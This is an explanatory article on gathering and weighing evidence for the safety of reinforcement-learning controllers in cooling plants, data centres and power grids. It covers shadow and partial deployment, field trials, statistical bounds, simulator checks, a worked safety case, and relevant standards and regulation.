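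In shadow operation, the learned controller receives live readings and makes decisions, but the existing controller still runs the equipment. Ali and colleagues began running theirs this way on 104 units in one hotel on 19 September 2026. They found that the fans in the smallest units were off in 23% of control cycles, although the exported records showed them always on. The learned controller had not been trained on some of these units, and the valve positions it chose for them tended to swing between extremes.

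Errors that build up over time stay hidden in shadow operation, because the existing controller keeps correcting the state. Suppose a blockage in one of the store's outlets raises the level by 0.6 per step, and the existing controller cancels this exactly. A new controller that proposes a correction of 0.5 is only 0.1 short at each step, which looks harmless in a log. If it were in control and kept applying 0.5, the level would rise from 5 to the limit in 50 steps.

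Giving a learned controller control of only part of a system shows the effects of its own actions while limiting the harm from a mistake. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this at a Chinese data centre in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their controller first ran four of the ten or eleven cooling units in each of two server rooms, and conventional controllers ran the rest. Because the other units may compensate for the learned controller's mistakes, a period without violations is weak evidence of how it would do alone.

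The length of a pilot usually depends on how long it takes to measure energy savings. Ali and colleagues calculate that four weeks are enough to measure a 10% saving to within about half its size, at 68% confidence. After four weeks without a violation, violations could still occur on up to 10% of days, at 95% confidence. Wider use covers more sites and seasons, but it also means a faulty software update can reach every site on the same day, a risk that a pilot at one site can't reveal.

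### Three field reports

Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, tested their controller on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building, alternating it daily with Trane's rule-based controller. The table compares this report with the other two.

| | Luo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
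| Duration | Two trials of three months | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | Since 19 September 2026 |
| Authority | Settings of the whole cooling plant, on alternate days | 4, then 6, then all cooling units | None yet (shadow) |
| Limits | 59 on actions, 24 on sensor readings | Air supplied to servers at most 25°C | Valve moves of at most 10 points every five minutes |
| Backup | Rule-based controller | Conventional control on the remaining units | Existing controller stays in charge |
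| Violations | Some, about as often as under the old controller | None | No outcomes yet |
| Disruptions described | Missing, stuck and drifting sensor readings | One sharp swing in server load | Missing energy readings from a faulty meter |

The data-centre result is the cleanest of the three, but it supports only a weak bound. Two thousand hours is about 83 days. If the days were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of days with a violation would be 3.5%, or about 13 days a year. The main comparison includes only 24 hours of full control in one room and 55 in the other, about three days in total. Three days without a violation give an upper bound of 63%. Conditions were also steady, with average server load in the compared periods varying by less than 8% in either room. Zhan and colleagues describe no failed cooling unit or loss of chilled water.

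In the building trials, control passed to the rule-based controller if the learned one broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the learned controller off, and only Trane's operators could switch it back on. Luo and colleagues mention these handovers but don't say how often they happened, so readers can't tell how much the result depended on the rule-based controller.

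They also loosened some limits after finding that both controllers broke them, or that the limits ruled out useful actions. That may have been sensible, since the building managers had never had to specify their limits so precisely. But violations counted before and after such a change are violations of different limits, so an assessor needs a dated list of the changes.

The controller's training continued every day, so each trial tested about 45 successive versions for one day each. The results are therefore evidence about the training procedure and its backup, but they do not give a useful bound for any single version.

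One behaviour from these trials shows how much a violation count depends on the sensors. The limit on the supply water was 45°F, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the main sensor was accurate. But if the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was 2°F over the limit and the log showed no violation.

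Outside reviewers are also cautious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the building trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to Google's. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind algorithm development.

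Field data are scarcest for combined disruptions, and waiting longer adds few cases. In the earlier storm example, if each episode is a day, two particular disruptions coincide about once in eight years, and all three about once in 22 years. A hundred sites would together record four or five triple coincidences a year, but several of those could come from a single storm. None of the three reports describes an episode in which two equipment failures coincided.

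### Checking a simulator against recorded disturbances

Most evidence about combined disruptions therefore has to come from simulation. Developers also need simulators for training, because a controller learning in a real data center could overheat servers. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives this as the reason for training offline. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) uses a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a specific facility, to evaluate actions before the real plant carries them out.

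To support a safety claim, the tester should start the simulator from the recorded state before each recorded disturbance, then apply the same disturbance and control actions. The smallest safety margin and the recovery time in the simulation should match the record. Average prediction error is a common check on a simulator, but it mostly reflects ordinary hours.

Suppose a server room has records of 19 disturbances, such as failed fans and sudden rises in load, and the simulator overestimates the smallest margin to the 25°C limit by at most 0.8°C in all of them. If the next disturbance comes from the same conditions, the chance of a larger overestimate is at most 1 in 20, by the argument behind BOKBO's calibration. The tester can allow for this error by counting a violation in simulation at 24.2°C instead of 25°C. If all 19 records are of single failures, this allowance doesn't cover two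 simultaneous failures.

Recovery time matters most when disruptions follow one another. The simulated room might recover from a failure in 10 minutes while the real one takes 15. If a second failure comes 12 minutes after the first, the simulated room will already have recovered, but the real room will still be recovering.

A simulator can also match the records and still get the effect of an action wrong. Ali and colleagues built one by looking up similar moments in the hotel's records. The old controller opened the valve when a room was hot, so open valves and hot rooms occurred together in the data. On some units, the simulator therefore behaved as if opening the valve heated the room. On 26 of 45 units, it also showed energy use falling as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. The team corrected the energy error, then dropped the simulator for the next version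 of the controller.

Luo and colleagues tested for this kind of error by changing one setting at a time, such as a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. They sometimes accepted a larger average error to get a model that responded correctly to actions. A tester should do the same for disruptions, for example by checking that failing one cooling unit in the model raises the temperature by a realistic amount.

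Errors also add up when one model approximates another. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a simulated nuclear reactor. Their detailed simulator needed days of computing for one change in power, so they trained the controller on a faster model fitted to the simulator's results and kept only every fifth time step. If the detailed simulator were accurate to 2°C and the fast model stayed within 1°C of it, the tester would have to tighten every temperature limit by 3°C. Brief peaks between the retained steps would need a further allowance.

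Physical tests of single components can replace some of the simulator's assumptions with measurements, such as how fast a valve moves or how much heat a unit removes with a dirty filter. Larger tests need a site where a violation does little harm. Zhan and colleagues built a rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and set a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the older learning methods performed poorly on the temperature limit, while the new controller had no violations in its six-hour runs.

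The simulator also has to include delays in the control software. Zhan and colleagues smooth their controller's commands by averaging each one with the previous four. The controller issues a command every five minutes, so if it suddenly calls for more cooling, only a fifth of the increase takes effect at first, and the full increase takes 20 minutes. This delay hardly matters in ordinary service, but it could matter a great deal when a cooling unit fails.

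### A safety case for a server room

A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must cover a given application in a given operating environment. The example below uses an imaginary server room with ten cooling units. A conventional controller takes over from the learned one when the air supplied to the servers reaches 24°C.

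| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Server load of 400 to 700 kW, normal chilled water, at most one cooling unit out of service |
| Claim | The air passes 25°C on at most one day in 1,000 |
| Argument | The learned controller seldom lets the air reach 24°C, and the takeover then keeps it below 25°C |
| Field evidence | 183 days without a takeover, and 72 takeover drills without a violation |
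| Simulation evidence | Load and combination tests throughout the domain, with the limit at 24.2°C |
| Assumptions | The takeover has its own sensors, and the drills are at least as hard as real takeovers |
| Counter-evidence | With two units out of service at 700 kW, the air reaches 26°C whatever the controller does |

The probability of a violation on a given day is

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{takeover}] \times \mathbb{P}[\text{violation} \mid \text{takeover}] \;+\; \mathbb{P}[\text{violation without a takeover}] .$$

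The 183 days bound the first probability at 2% and the 72 drills bound the second at 5%, each with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.1%, or one day in 1,000, with 95% joint confidence. Establishing the same bound by counting violations directly would take 2,995 days without a violation, or more than eight years.

The saving depends on the last term being negligible, and neither the test days nor the drills establish that. The designer has to give the takeover controller its own sensors, so that one frozen sensor can't disable both controllers, and then inject sensor faults to check that it doesn't. The test days also have to include summer and high load, and the learned controller has to stay unchanged throughout the test.

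In each drill, operators switch off a cooling unit at high load and let the air reach 24°C. In some drills they can add a second fault, such as a late sensor reading, to get real data on combined disruptions without waiting years for them. They need a safe way to stop the drill, such as slowing the servers down.

The counter-evidence stays in the case because it explains the limits of the operating domain. An operator who later wants to run with two units under repair can see that the claim doesn't cover that situation. They would have to limit the server load during repairs or install another unit.

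The case also needs conditions for withdrawing it. If a reading exceeds 25°C within the domain or a takeover fails to start, the room should return to conventional control until someone has found the cause. New tests should follow retraining, a new cooling unit, recalibrated sensors, a load above 700 kW, or a disturbance in which the simulator's margin is wrong by more than 0.8°C. The claim would have failed after a single takeover during the 183 days, which would have raised the first bound to 3.0% and the product to 0.15%.

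Ali and colleagues set much looser conditions for their hotel. Their system can put a unit's controller in charge after five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it takes the controller out of charge when the measured rate reaches 60%. These rules may be tolerable for guests' comfort, but they would be useless for servers. The newer version of their controller learns every night, so a case that requires 183 days with an unchanged controller could never cover it. They accept an update only after checking it on recorded data, and every version is subject to a fixed limit on valve movement.

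A case for a grid controller would need more claims. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) list three constraints that operators must always respect: lines stay within their thermal limits, voltage stays within a safe range, and generation matches demand. Each constraint needs its own claim and evidence. They note that many traditional optimisation methods use a simplified power-flow model that ignores voltage. Tests on such a model can't support the voltage claim, however many episodes they contain.

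### What standards and law require

AMLAS, a method from safety researchers at the University of York, divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers produce a written argument at each stage and go back to an earlier one if verification fails. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning and replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. If developers use a simulator, it has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating environment. A separate team writes the verification plan and doesn't show it to the developers. After deployment, a log of erroneous behaviour has to record whole sequences of states, because a single bad action may not explain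 a failure.

Neither version sets a failure rate. In their example, Imrie and colleagues choose the thresholds for a simulated delivery vehicle, which must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10% and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Goal reached | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
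| 250 starts close to the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The second row shows why targeted tests are useful. The vehicle met all three requirements on average from random starts but only one from starts near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues send it back for more development. The first row doesn't establish that the vehicle reaches the required 60% of goals from random starts, because with 500 trials the 95% lower bound is only 57%. The average of 15.5 steps also doesn't show that individual missions stayed within 20.

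The formulas for their model checker also mistakenly swap the codes for arriving and colliding, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results are clearly based on the intended meaning, but the error shows why someone independent should check both the controller and the case for acceptance.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor works as designed but performs poorly in glare. It requires developers to look for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones, and to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, but it doesn't specify the values. The machine-learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires a defined operating domain and evidence that the learned component is robust within it. The failure rates come from existing aircraft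 rules, under which a catastrophic failure of a large airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argued that no amount of testing could demonstrate that rate.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. Providers must test against metrics and probability thresholds that they define beforehand, and the Act doesn't set the values. Its high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity and in critical digital infrastructure. A controller that only saves energy may fall outside the list, because the Act describes safety components as protecting the infrastructure without being needed for it to function. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed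 the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Whole-system targets or engineered backups

Since the rules don't specify the numbers, developers and assessors have to decide what kind of evidence is enough. They can set a maximum violation rate for the complete system and accept any design shown to meet it. Or they can rely on a backup that engineers can analyse, and assume that the learned controller may fail at any time.

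The best argument for a whole-system target is that every violation counts against it, whatever the cause. A backup can share a sensor or a power supply with the controller, or have no safe action left, as seems to have happened with Malik's grid filter. An analysis of the backup includes only the failures that somebody thought of. A target also permits a fair comparison with the old controller, which may violate the limits too. In the building trials, the rule-based controller broke the limits about as often as the learned one.

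Supporters of engineered backups reply that nobody can count events too rare to observe. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points to power grids, where operators plan for credible failures instead of typical days and treat monitoring and fallback as part of the design. A simple backup can also stay the same while the controller changes. This matters for controllers that learn every night, since no version runs long enough to build up an operating record.

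The case for backups is stronger for rare combined disruptions, because the alternative is often an estimate from an unverified model. But a backup reduces the testing needed only if someone has measured how often it fails when needed. The 72 server-room drills measured this. Without them, the 183 days would support a claim of one day in 50 instead of one in 1,000.

A backup can also enforce one limit but put other limits at risk. For example, when a protection device disconnects an overloaded power line, the rerouted power can start a cascade, as in the blackout simulations. Engineers can prove that the device acts in time, but they still have to test the whole grid with the line out, at high load and with other equipment already out of service.
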